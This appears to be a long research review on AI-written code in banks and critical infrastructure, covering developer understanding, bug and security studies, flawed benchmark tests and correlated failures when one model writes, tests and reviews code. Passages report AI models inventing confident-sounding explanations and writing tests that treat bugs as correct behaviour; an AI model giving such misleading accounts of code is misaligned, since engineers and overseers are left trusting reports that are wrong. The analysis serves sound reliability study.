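Suppose that at 2 a.m. the bank from the earlier example starts sending each payment twice. The change history lists an engineer who merged an agent's change four months earlier, after the tests passed. The team on duty wakes her, but she has to work out the code almost from scratch while the double payments continue. A colleague who studied that code last month could have found the fault sooner, but he isn't listed in the history because he never changed the code. The bank may not have foreseen this risk, because the five people listed all appeared to know the service.

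Wheeler goes too far in claiming that no adjustment can fix these records, because every pattern of authorship is now compatible with full understanding or none. An unreliable clue can still be useful. Oertel and colleagues' participants found errors about twice as fast in code they had generated as in unfamiliar code. The engineer who merged a change is therefore a better person to call than a random colleague, provided that she took an active part and the work was recent. Authorship becomes a weaker clue as agents do more of the work alone.

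Wheeler offers an argument and no new data. The paper predicts that teams with a healthy truck factor but little real understanding will struggle with unfamiliar incidents. Researchers cannot test this prediction until they can measure what a whole team understands.

In the meantime, an operator could ask its engineers directly. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues suggests picking files that change often, checking which ones AI wrote, and testing whether two engineers can explain each one. The team on duty could then call those engineers first. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using such tests to judge individuals, because this would give staff a reason to hide what they do not know.

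### Did teams ever understand their code?

One objection is that AI has taken away little understanding, because most teams never understood their code anyway. There is evidence for this in a 2016 study, cited by Wheeler, in which Avelino and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of 133 popular software projects had a truck factor of one or two. The truck factor is the number of developers a project can lose before it is in serious trouble, so most of these projects depended on very few people long before coding agents existed.

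Code that two people understand is in a much better position than code that nobody understands. During an outage, a team can manage if one person knows the faulty part and the others can reach that person. If an AI agent wrote the part and nobody studied it, the team may have no one to call.

An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study compared AI-written code to the machine code that compilers produce. Programmers once wanted to check that machine code, but most of them eventually stopped, and on this view they will stop reading AI-written code too. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules, and people can still read and reason about the source code they gave it. A request in ordinary English leaves many decisions open, and an agent may write different programs from the same request. Reading the request is therefore a poor way to predict what the program will do.

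The objection is more convincing for old systems whose authors have left. The current staff are already in much the same position as Oertel and colleagues' participants who worked with unfamiliar code, so they have less understanding to lose when AI writes the changes. The loss is greater for new code, because the developers who would have written it might have stayed for years.

### Can AI explain the code when someone needs it?

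Another objection is that people do not need to understand code in advance if AI can explain it in seconds. Explanations can help. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked for explanations or asked about concepts scored well, and some of Ahmad's students learned from them. Borg and colleagues cite a survey of 669 users of IBM's coding assistant, who used it mainly to understand code rather than generate it.

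It is easier to get an explanation of code from AI than to tell whether the explanation is right. One source in Tavantzis and colleagues' review warns that an AI model may "invent a confident-sounding reason" when it lacks information about why code exists. Ahmad found that students often turned to AI when they lacked the knowledge needed to check its answers. Choudhuri concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to judge it.

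An engineer can check some explanations by turning them into predictions. If an AI model's explanation is that the bank's service never sends a payment twice, the engineer can interrupt a payment in a test copy of the system and see what happens. A second payment would prove the explanation wrong. But the fault might appear only when the first payment goes through and its confirmation gets lost, and an engineer who does not know the service may never think to test that.

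This method does not work for claims about why the code was written as it was. A limit on payments might exist because of a law, a contract or a past accident. If nobody wrote the reason down, the AI model can only guess. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study had to ask the original developer about such reasons and pointed out that "the model has no way to ask".

An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal the problem. After the bank's rewrite, an AI model could describe every line of the new payment service correctly without mentioning the safeguard, because it is no longer in the code. During an outage, engineers have less time to check an explanation, and a repair based on a wrong one could make matters worse.

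### From short tasks to critical systems

The experiments tested people on small exercises, which are very different from the software that runs a power grid or railway. A trial at ANZ Bank, which Borg and colleagues cite, came somewhat closer to that kind of work. About 100 participants completed Python exercises 42% faster with an AI assistant and said it helped them understand code, but the exercises were programming puzzles, not changes to the bank's own systems.

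The direction of the effect probably carries over. People tend to remember what they have worked out for themselves, and Shen and Tamkin found the same gap among experienced programmers as among newer ones. The size may be very different, because Oertel and colleagues used single functions that people could read in minutes, whereas a fault in a large system may depend on interactions among many parts. Some participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with task size, but the experiment did not test this.

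Engineers of critical systems also have advantages that students lack. A grid engineer who has never read the code may still know exactly when a circuit breaker should open, and so can recognise when the software behaves wrongly. People may also be more careful when the stakes are high. Eleven participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they were more comfortable handing work to AI if it was simple, easy to check or not critical. But deadlines can override this caution, as the developer with the "landmine" found.

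Both experiments used AI models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Better models might write clearer code and give more accurate explanations. They might also make so few visible mistakes that developers see less reason to read their code.

A more relevant experiment would test engineers at a bank or utility on changes they had merged six months earlier, some written by hand and others by an agent. The engineers would predict how each change behaves in unusual conditions, then look for planted faults in a test copy. This would show how well they can still explain and predict the code they are responsible for, after normal forgetting and with the complexity of a real system.

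## Does AI-written code have more bugs, and are they harder to see?

In the best comparison so far, changes by AI coding agents caused about as many bugs as changes by people, or slightly fewer. The results for security are less encouraging. There is little good evidence on whether reviewers miss AI mistakes more often than human ones, though some AI mistakes are hard to see.

The number of bugs in a change, the harm each bug can do and the chance that somebody notices it in time can all move in different directions. The total harm also depends on how many changes a team makes:

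expected harm = changes × bugs per change × share of bugs that escape × average harm per escaped bug

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week that contain ten bugs, and review and testing catch eight of them, so two reach users. If AI raises output to 209 changes and nothing else differs, about four bugs reach users. AI would have to cut the bugs per change by more than half to bring that number back to two. If the extra work also lowers the share of bugs caught from 80% to 70%, about six reach users.

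### Bugs per change

To compare AI with people, researchers must first identify which code AI wrote. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, relied on labels that AI tools leave in a project's history, such as the name of an AI account or a line crediting an AI co-author. They collected 302,579 labelled commits from 6,299 popular public projects, up to March 2026. They then ran static analysis, which checks code without running it, on the files before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to AI only if it was new and was on a line the commit had changed.

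| Kind of problem | Number introduced | Share of all problems | Share of commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Code smells are signs of untidy code, such as unused variables, that make later changes harder but rarely cause a failure. About 9% of commits introduced at least one problem of any kind, with rates from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Google's Gemini. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and judged about 86% of them to be real.

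More than four fifths of the correctness problems were references to something that did not exist. In one popular project, the AI agent Devin passed along a value named "cache" that nobody had defined, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. The maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

The latest version of the code still contained 22.7% of the problems. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old as for newer ones, so developers probably remove most problems early and rarely return to the rest.

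Liu and colleagues did not compare these figures with human commits because they did not trust any group of commits to be purely human. Many developers use AI without labeling it, and people often edit AI's code before committing it. The study therefore shows that AI introduces many problems, but not whether it introduces more than people do.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared how often agent and human pull requests contained bug-inducing commits, the changes that researchers identify as the source of a later bug. They identified agents' pull requests from account names, branch names and co-author credits. They then randomly sampled 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind, from before late November 2025, drawing equal numbers from the same Python projects at the same stage of each project's use of agents. The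 rates for agents were similar to or lower than those for humans, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that AI-written changes are no buggier than human ones, but the comparison has weaknesses. Developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to get right. The human group may include code that people wrote with unlabelled AI help, which would make the groups look more alike. The researchers also left out rejected pull requests, so the results cover only the agents' work that reviewers accepted. The comparison also misses bugs that nobody had found yet.

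The size of a change matters too. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran static analysis on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. Some agents seemed to introduce far more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared once they adjusted for the amount of code changed. If AI makes the typical change larger, bugs per change can rise even when bugs per line stay the same.

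*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people modify agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those modifications are corrections. Both kinds of code could therefore need the same number of corrections. For example, if developers change 50 of every 100 human-written pieces and a fifth of those changes are corrections, they make ten corrections. If they change 30 of every 100 AI-written pieces and a third of those changes are corrections, they also make ten.

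At the company that He and colleagues studied, neither the share of reverted changes nor the bug fixes that followed AI-written changes gave clear evidence of extra faults. But according to Wheeler, Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported that incidents per pull request had tripled. That figure combines human and AI-written changes, so it cannot show which caused the incidents.

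### Security flaws and their severity

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the severity of flaws in AI and human code. It covered the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. On the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, the median flaw scored 7.0 in code attributed to AI and 7.1 in code attributed to people, a difference that could easily be chance. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the flaws in AI code over a network, compared with 80.8% of those in human code.

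These results depend on a program that classified code as AI-written or human-written. It was right 71.8% of the time on a test set that was half AI and half human, where random labels would score 50%. Its published error rates imply that it mislabelled about 29% of the human code as AI-written. That is a serious problem because Wang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote only 25% to 45% of files, depending on the language. They also put AI's contribution at 60% or more throughout 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until that November. Wrong labels mix the two groups, so their severity scores could look similar even if there is a real difference.

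*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), by contrast, found that AI code was simpler than human code and had fewer design and maintenance problems, but more high-severity security flaws.

The best-known security figures come from Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for flaws and so profits from concern about them. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode gave 11 new AI models 80 programming tasks and checked whether the code was secure. GPT-5.5 did best, with 68% of its solutions passing, and six of the models scored between 50% and 53%. The average pass rate across the more than 100 models Veracode has tested over the years is 56%.

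Results vary widely by type of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) gives a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code in other people's web browsers. Yet the code usually looks fine. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), more than 95% of solutions had correct syntax, meaning they followed the rules of the programming language.

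Veracode's failure rate of 44% is far higher than the rates researchers find in real projects. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that about 12% of the AI-written GitHub files it covers had an identifiable security flaw, and Liu and colleagues found new security problems in 1.7% of commits. These figures are compatible because most ordinary changes do nothing that could create a given flaw, whereas a security test uses tasks designed to make the flaw possible. Veracode's headline figures also do not include how often human programmers fail the same tasks.

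### A retry that pays twice

The missing safeguard in the bank's payment service shows how a change can be wrong without looking wrong. Suppose the bank asks an agent to make payments more reliable when the connection to the payment network is poor, and the agent writes this:

```python
def send_payment(payment):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return network.transfer(payment.account, payment.amount)
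        except Timeout:
            continue
    raise PaymentFailed(payment.id)
```

The function sends the network a request to transfer the money. If no reply arrives in time, it tries again, making at most three attempts before it reports a failure. A reviewer would like that the code is short, doesn't retry forever, retries only after a timeout, and doesn't hide the final error.

The mistake is treating a timeout as a failed payment, when it means only that no reply arrived. Suppose a customer pays a bill of $80. The network takes the $80, but its confirmation never reaches the bank. The function times out and sends a new request. Nothing in that request identifies it as a repeat, so the network takes another $80. This time the confirmation arrives, and the bank's service records one successful payment, although the customer has paid $160. If all three confirmations go missing, the customer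 pays $240 and the service reports that the payment failed.

Ordinary tests would not catch this. They use a stand-in for the network so that no real money moves. In one test, the stand-in accepts the payment immediately, and the function should return a receipt. In another, it times out once and then accepts. In a third, it times out every time, and the function should report a failure. The code passes all three, and together they run every line. But the stand-in never takes the money before timing out, so it cannot produce a double payment.

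A better test would have the stand-in record the transfer but send no reply, and would then check that the customer paid only $80. Whoever writes that test has to realise that a reply can go missing after the money has moved.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt so that the network can recognise a repeat:

```python
return network.transfer(payment.account, payment.amount, key=payment.id)
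```

This works only if the network checks the key, and a reviewer cannot tell from the function alone whether it does. If the agent had created a new key for each attempt, the line would look almost identical and the customer could still pay twice.

Human programmers make this mistake too. A general static-analysis tool would probably miss it no matter who wrote the code, because every name in the code exists and no line matches a known dangerous pattern. Studies that count these tools' warnings therefore leave out many of the bugs that are hardest to see.

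### When tests misjudge a change

Benchmarks for AI models provide unusually good evidence of how often tests are wrong, because researchers have checked the benchmarks' tests. SWE-bench is a set of real faults that developers of open-source Python projects have already repaired. An AI model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if the patched program passes tests hidden from the model.

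SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems, which experts had already screened for unfair tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's older models could not reliably solve. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is at least 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so correct patches failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

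OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

Most of these flaws cause tests to reject good code, which wastes time but does not harm users. Tests that accept bad code are more dangerous for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's engineers found these too, and named weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main flaw in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

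*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports a search for AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests but were wrong. The researchers looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' own repairs, examined 77 of them by hand, and confirmed that 22 were wrong. From this they estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the AI tools' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Half of the 22 passed every test that the projects' developers had written.

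The AI tools in that study are now old, and newer ones may produce fewer wrong patches. But the tests have the same gaps whichever tool wrote the patch. The researchers also had a correct human repair to compare with each patch, while a bank that asks an agent for a new feature has no correct version to check it against.

### Do reviewers notice?

Some bugs in AI-written code are easy to see, such as an undefined variable, which an automatic check can find in seconds. A project that leaves one in place for weeks has probably not run the check or has ignored it. As teams get better at removing such errors, a larger share of the remaining bugs will pass the checks, like the double payment, so bugs can become harder to see on average even while their number falls.

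The style of AI code may also affect reviewers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI code in Python, Java and C. The AI-written functions were more uniform in style and had about half as many lines and half as many possible paths through the code. Short, regular code is quicker to read, but some of the missing paths may be checks for unusual cases that a human programmer would have added, and missing checks are hard for a reviewer to notice.

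Managers describe a similar problem in a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that leaders of US technology companies rated AI's code above their own staff's at review, praising its clean structure and few obvious bugs. They also reported that AI code caused nearly twice as many critical problems in use as human code that colleagues had reviewed. The problems occurred in unusual cases, when several operations ran at once, and during complicated changes of state. The double payment is a bug of this kind. But these are managers' impressions, collected by a company that benefits if customers believe faults appear only after release. Most teams in the survey also said they often release AI code without checking it line by line, so the bugs may have gone unnoticed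 because nobody looked for them.

### Newer models and old bugs

The opposing view is that AI's error rates are falling quickly and that human code was never very good. Leading models' scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may be misleading because about 30% of the tasks are broken, but even if those tasks accounted for 30 points of it, about 27 points would have come from sound tasks. Some models may also have seen solutions during training. OpenAI found clear signs of this in SWE-bench Verified and fewer in SWE-bench Pro.

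Security has improved much less. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% earlier. An average across many models can hide progress by the best ones, however. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, passed 68% of the tasks, so an operator that uses only that model should expect fewer flaws than average, although it still failed nearly a third of the tasks.

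AI also removes old problems. The commits in Liu and colleagues' study removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced. But they introduced more correctness problems than they removed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they removed. These totals are rough, because a problem counts as removed even if AI only deleted the code around it. Commits that add features also tend to add problems, whoever writes them. Wang and colleagues report that AI introduced a larger share of security flaws than it repaired in every language they examined, but they contradict this elsewhere by saying that it usually repaired more than it introduced. The Bun rewrite shows that AI can remove far more problems than it adds when a project has thorough tests and a working version to copy.

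Much of this evidence predates current models. The study of wrong patches appeared in March 2025, Wang and colleagues' data end in mid-2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data end in November 2025. Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026 but include many commits by older models. Only Veracode's tests from the summer of 2026 cover fairly recent models, and they measure security alone.

The software in these studies also differs from the software in a substation or an infusion pump. Liu and colleagues examined only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues examined only Python. Much control software uses other languages, and it has to respond on time and cope with failing equipment. AI models are trained on fewer public examples of such code, which could raise their error rates. But developers of control software often work from stricter specifications and test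 more thoroughly, so they might catch more of the errors before release.

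## How can one mistake reach many systems?

Most bugs harm only the organisation that made them, but a mistake can reach many systems in three ways. An AI model can learn a flawed pattern from public code and reproduce it for many users. A bug can enter a library or service that many organisations share. If the same model writes a program, its tests and its review, it can miss the same mistake at each step, in every organisation that uses it this way.

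### A flaw that models learned from public code

For more than a decade, programmers have copied a short piece of code that turns a computer into a simple web server. It adds the path a visitor asks for to the name of a public folder and returns the file it finds there. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder". If the public folder is /home/myapp/, a request for ../../etc/passwd leads out of it to a system file that lists the computer's users. Security researchers call this flaw path traversal.

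*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced the code to a snippet that someone posted on GitHub in 2010. A developer warned in 2012 that it was unsafe. Others repeated the warning in 2014 and 2018, and each time someone replied that the code was safe. The code also spread through programming courses, a document for Mozilla developers and a page on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow with more than 758,000 views.

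The flaw lasted partly because the obvious test misses it. Web browsers usually remove the dots before sending a request, so a developer who tries the attack in a browser sees nothing wrong. An attacker can use a program that leaves the dots in. Developers who relied on a browser all missed the flaw for the same reason, so this was a common-cause failure of human checks.

Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for similar code, ran the suspicious projects and successfully attacked 1,756 of them. They then asked eight chatbots, counting different modes of Copilot separately, to write such a server ten times each without outside libraries, and 76 of the 80 servers had the flaw. It remained in 42 after the researchers asked the chatbots to make their code secure. When they instead asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 had the flaw.

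Some of these chatbots, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, and current ones may do better. The experiment also can't show where the models learned the pattern, or whether they would have written it anyway because it is the most obvious solution. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), a study of mistakes that fit in a single statement of code, provides more direct evidence of copying. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, helped avoid some of these bugs, but it reproduced known bugs word for word up to twice as often as the known correct versions.

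Users of different AI models can also end up with the same flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports on three models given identical requests for small automation tools. Every script for watching folders allowed path traversal, every email program shared another flaw, and only three of the flaws found in the study were unique to one model. Models still differ in how often they make each mistake. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model had its own mix of flaws, which recurred across unrelated kinds of application. An attacker who knows which model wrote a program therefore has a good idea of which flaws to look for.

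### One faulty file in a shared product

Most programs include libraries that other people wrote, and many rely on outside services. A supplier may accept a faulty change and publish it in an update, which customers install, often automatically. Those customers then run the same bug at the same time, even if they have nothing else in common.

In July 2024, one faulty file in an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed many of its customers' computers. The outage hit transport, police and hospital systems in the United States, according to a Guardian report that Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) cite in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. These systems failed together because they ran the same product. This differs from a cascade, where one sector's failure disrupts another that depends on it.

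Jackson (2024), in *AI-Generated Code is Causing Outages and Security Issues in Businesses*, writes that the CrowdStrike incident was not specifically related to AI-generated code. A bug in the company's validation process caused it by letting "problematic content data" through. All the customers depended on that validation, so one bug exposed them all. A hospital could have tested its own programs thoroughly and still lost the use of its computers that day.

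AI-written code can spread the same way. The rewritten version of Bun, for example, reached Claude Code's users. Shared code doesn't always come from a company. The PHP flaws of October 2026 were in an open-source programming language that many websites use.

A bad update can cause failures everywhere at once because all the systems receive it together. The path-traversal flaw spread more slowly, and each copy does no harm until someone sends a request that triggers it. But an attacker who has learned to exploit one copy can automate the attack against the others.

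### When one model writes the code, the tests and the review

Suppose a coding agent writes the bank's payment function and treats a timeout as a failed payment, as in the earlier example. The bank then has the same model write the tests. The model again assumes that a timeout means the payment failed, so none of the tests covers a double payment, and they all pass. Finally, the model reviews the change and finds nothing wrong, because it makes the same assumption. Other banks that use the model in this way may have the same bug, along with passing tests and an approved review.

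Research on AI-written tests partly supports this account. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models wrote tests for code that already contained a bug. On average, 3.84% of the tests treated the bug as correct behaviour, only 2.98% exposed it, and the rest did neither. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to write more misleading tests from buggy code, but also more useful ones from corrected code. This suggests they follow the code more closely, whether or not it is right.

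*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) describes a program that wrongly treated two pieces of text as different because it stored them in different formats. A test that a model wrote from this program required the answer "false", while a test written from the correct program required "true". The first test passes while the bug remains and fails once someone fixes it, so a developer who trusts the test might undo the fix.

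Giving the model a description of what the code should do may help only slightly, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026). The models in that study received such a description and inputs that would trigger the faults, but the corrected tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. The models often failed to work out the right answer.

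These studies examined tests, and a model might do better as a reviewer. The size of any improvement matters because AI tools already review most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An operator could use different models to write, test and review code, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. The versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. A two-version system controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and turned them red whenever the two programs' outputs differed. This protected trains from a mistake in one program, but not from a mistake that both programs made, because their outputs would match and the signals wouldn't turn red.

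*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

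Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. More than one programmer made the same mistake when using an angle to check whether three points lay on a straight line. The points do so if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot one of the two cases.

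Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations for why people who work separately make the same mistakes. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, when a team improves its testing, a larger share of its remaining bugs may also exist in other systems.

The experiment covered one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that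 life-critical software needs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They paired 23 models with three programming languages and produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests.

| Measure | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
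| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

More than half of the agents' programs passed all of these tests. Many of the others made the same geometry mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different programming languages.

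The table's apparent result, that agents fail more independently than students, depends on which programs are included. The students all wrote in Pascal. Among the agents' 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 tests, compared with about three expected if the programs failed independently.

Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs into every possible group of three, average failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. Much of this drop came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. A group fails only when at least two of its members are wrong together, so the remaining failures are shared ones. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests.

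Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on a wider range of problems, 224 tasks from programming contests. In about 66% of program pairs, both programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure rose to 72% for extreme inputs, such as the largest value a program must accept. Part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder for all programs, but checks that fail together protect an operator less, whatever the cause.

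Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and 27% when one model wrote all three. Each of the 12 models gained more from combining with other models than with copies of itself. But no combination beat the best single model, which suggests that an operator should choose a strong model before paying for several weaker ones. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. They also left out the easiest and hardest problems, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work.

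Studies disagree on whether better models make more varied mistakes. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models' mistakes overlapped less with those of the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Neither of the last two results concerns code, but both suggest that the fact that models come from different companies is weak evidence that their judgments are independent.

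### Calculating the effect of shared causes

Safety engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much common causes weaken a set of safeguards. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, includes a method for estimating β from a checklist about a system's design and operation.

The same calculation works for checks on code. If each of two checks misses a fraction q of bugs, the fraction that passes both is

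P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two checks each miss 10% of bugs and the misses are independent, 1% of bugs pass both. If 30% of the misses share a cause, the result is 0.3 × 0.1 + (0.7 × 0.1)² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. The first term covers bugs that both checks miss for the same reason, and the second covers bugs that each check misses for its own reason. Out of 1,000 bugs, about 35 would escape instead of 10.

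A third check of the same kind barely helps, because a bug that escapes through a common cause passes all three:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Bugs that pass two checks | Bugs that pass three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With β at 30%, even a hundred such checks would let through 3% of bugs. A different kind of check can catch more of the bugs that the first check misses, even if it is less accurate overall. Suppose the bank replaces its second AI review with an engineer who misses 20% of bugs, twice as many as the AI, but for unrelated reasons. Then 2% of bugs (0.1 × 0.2) get past both checks, compared with 3.5% before. Knight and Leveson's result gives reason to doubt that an engineer's mistakes would be entirely unrelated to the AI's. An engineer who reads the AI's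 verdict first may also simply accept it.

The 30% figure is only an illustration. The experiments above do not provide a value for AI review, because they measured how often programs fail together rather than how often reviewers miss the same bug. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every check. In practice, two checks might share a weakness that a third does not have.

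### How much of this spread has reached critical systems?

The CrowdStrike outage is direct evidence that one mistake in a shared product can disrupt critical services, but AI was not the reported cause. The evidence about AI comes from other settings. Akhoundali and colleagues attacked public web projects, and some owners said they used the code only for development or testing. The measurements of correlated errors come from contest problems, test questions and a simplified missile-defence program. The claim that AI will spread the same bug among banks, railways or grid operators is therefore an inference from these results.

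Jackson reports that staff at Sonar, a code-verification company, said they had heard first-hand about repeated outages at major financial institutions whose developers blamed AI. But Sonar sells a remedy for such problems, and the article doesn't name the institutions or describe a bug that any two of them shared. Even if the accounts are accurate, the outages may have come from separate local mistakes.

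For a weakness in AI models to put the same bug into several operators' software, the operators would have to use models with that weakness for similar tasks, and the bug would have to pass each operator's own checks. This seems more plausible for payment software or customer websites, where many firms need similar functions, than for a controller built for one type of substation. Where a single vendor supplies many operators, the vendor's use of AI may matter more than the operators' own use.

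### Is shared code repaired once for everyone?

An important advantage of shared code is that a flaw in one library is easier to fix than the same flaw in a thousand separate pieces of code. When the maintainers of a library repair a bug, every user can install the same correction. If a thousand organisations write their own versions, each has to find and fix its own bugs, and most have fewer people looking.

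AI-generated copies lack this advantage. The path-traversal flaw appeared with different variable names and in different styles, so Akhoundali and colleagues needed a separate patch for each project. They used GPT-4 to write the patches and produced 1,600 that passed their automatic checks. They then sent full details and a patch to 464 projects, but only 63 (about 14%) fixed the flaw. Among the 31 most popular projects, which they contacted privately, 13 fixed it. AI had made the patches easier to produce, but a person at each project still had to read the message, trust it and act. Some projects had no maintainer, and two maintainers assumed that the report was spam.

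The same study shows that repair is easier when copies keep a link to the original. The most popular project in the data had more than 5,200 forks, or copies made by other people, and most of them probably had the flaw too. Their owners could get the repair by updating. A program that a chatbot wrote has no original to update from. The chatbot's developer can train the next model to avoid the mistake, but this doesn't fix code that people already have.

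A single correction can work for every user, but it helps only those who install it, and a grid operator may take much longer to do so than a web service. Automatic updates shorten the delay, but they also spread faulty files quickly, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers, and a crashed computer may be unable to download the repair. A staged rollout delays the correction for some users so that a fault in it does not reach everyone.

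## How does a bug survive testing and months of normal use?

A bug can survive testing and months of normal use if it causes a failure only under conditions that the tests didn't cover and that normal use rarely produces. For example, Microsoft traced the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026, to a change that had run on its servers since July without trouble.

Microsoft 365 includes Outlook, Teams and Exchange Online, the service that stores and delivers email. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and was one of several big technology failures that month. It affected hundreds of NHS hospitals, GP practices and community services in Britain. Hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. At a German theme park hotel, chlorine alerts evidently depended on an office system, and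 Okunytė (2026) reported in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that 15 guests were injured after the outage blocked the alerts.

Microsoft said during the outage that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI". Its final report also ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista (2026). Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but human programmers have long made mistakes of this kind. The case shows how latent defects behave, but it isn't evidence against AI-written code.

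### Lock contention

The July change was a fix for an earlier problem in Microsoft's gateway servers, the computers that connect users to Microsoft 365. The fix contained a defect called lock contention.

A server works on many requests at once, and some of them need the same data, such as a count of open connections. If two tasks both read the count as 500 and each adds one, both write 501 and the server loses track of a connection. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time while the others wait. Lock contention occurs when many tasks queue for the same lock.

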